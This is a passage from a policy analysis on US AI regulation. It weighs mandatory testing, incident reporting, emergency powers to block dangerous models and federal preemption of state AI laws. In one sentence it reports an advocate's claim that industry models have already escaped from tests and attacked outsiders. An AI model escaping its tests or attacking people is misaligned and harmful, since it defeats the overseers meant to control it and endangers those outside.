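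Supporters of a strong law answer that the core concerns are too serious for light rules. Jacobs argues that the industry can't be left to police itself, since its models have already escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. Requiring companies to report such an incident does more to protect later victims than the first one. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, officials would need to act before its release, and none of the state laws gives them the power to do that.

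Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different powers. The fear of abuse is a good reason to limit blocking orders with published criteria, quick review by a judge and an expiry date, but not to oppose compulsory testing or incident reports, which give officials information without letting them decide who may sell a product. The case for acting before release supports a power to block the few most dangerous models more clearly than it supports requiring a license for every advanced model.

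A compromise along these lines might include:

- compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, which build on what companies promised in the Accord;
- an emergency power to block a model, with a threshold lower than Anthropic's but more precise than "unacceptably dangerous";
- one federal incident report that also satisfied the states' reporting rules, so that companies could stop filing duplicates.

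Trump could describe the first item as his own policy, since the Accord says its commitments may eventually belong in law. The states could easily accept the last item, because all three frontier safety laws already let officials approve a federal reporting standard.

Preemption would be harder to settle. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Democrats' victory has made that trade less attractive to them. They might still agree to override state rules on the pace of AI development, such as the "speed limits" proposed in California, because a single state can't sensibly set the pace for the whole country. In return, they would probably want CAISI to have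 the power to set a speed limit, as in the SAFE AI Act, and Trump hasn't indicated that he would sign a bill that grants it.
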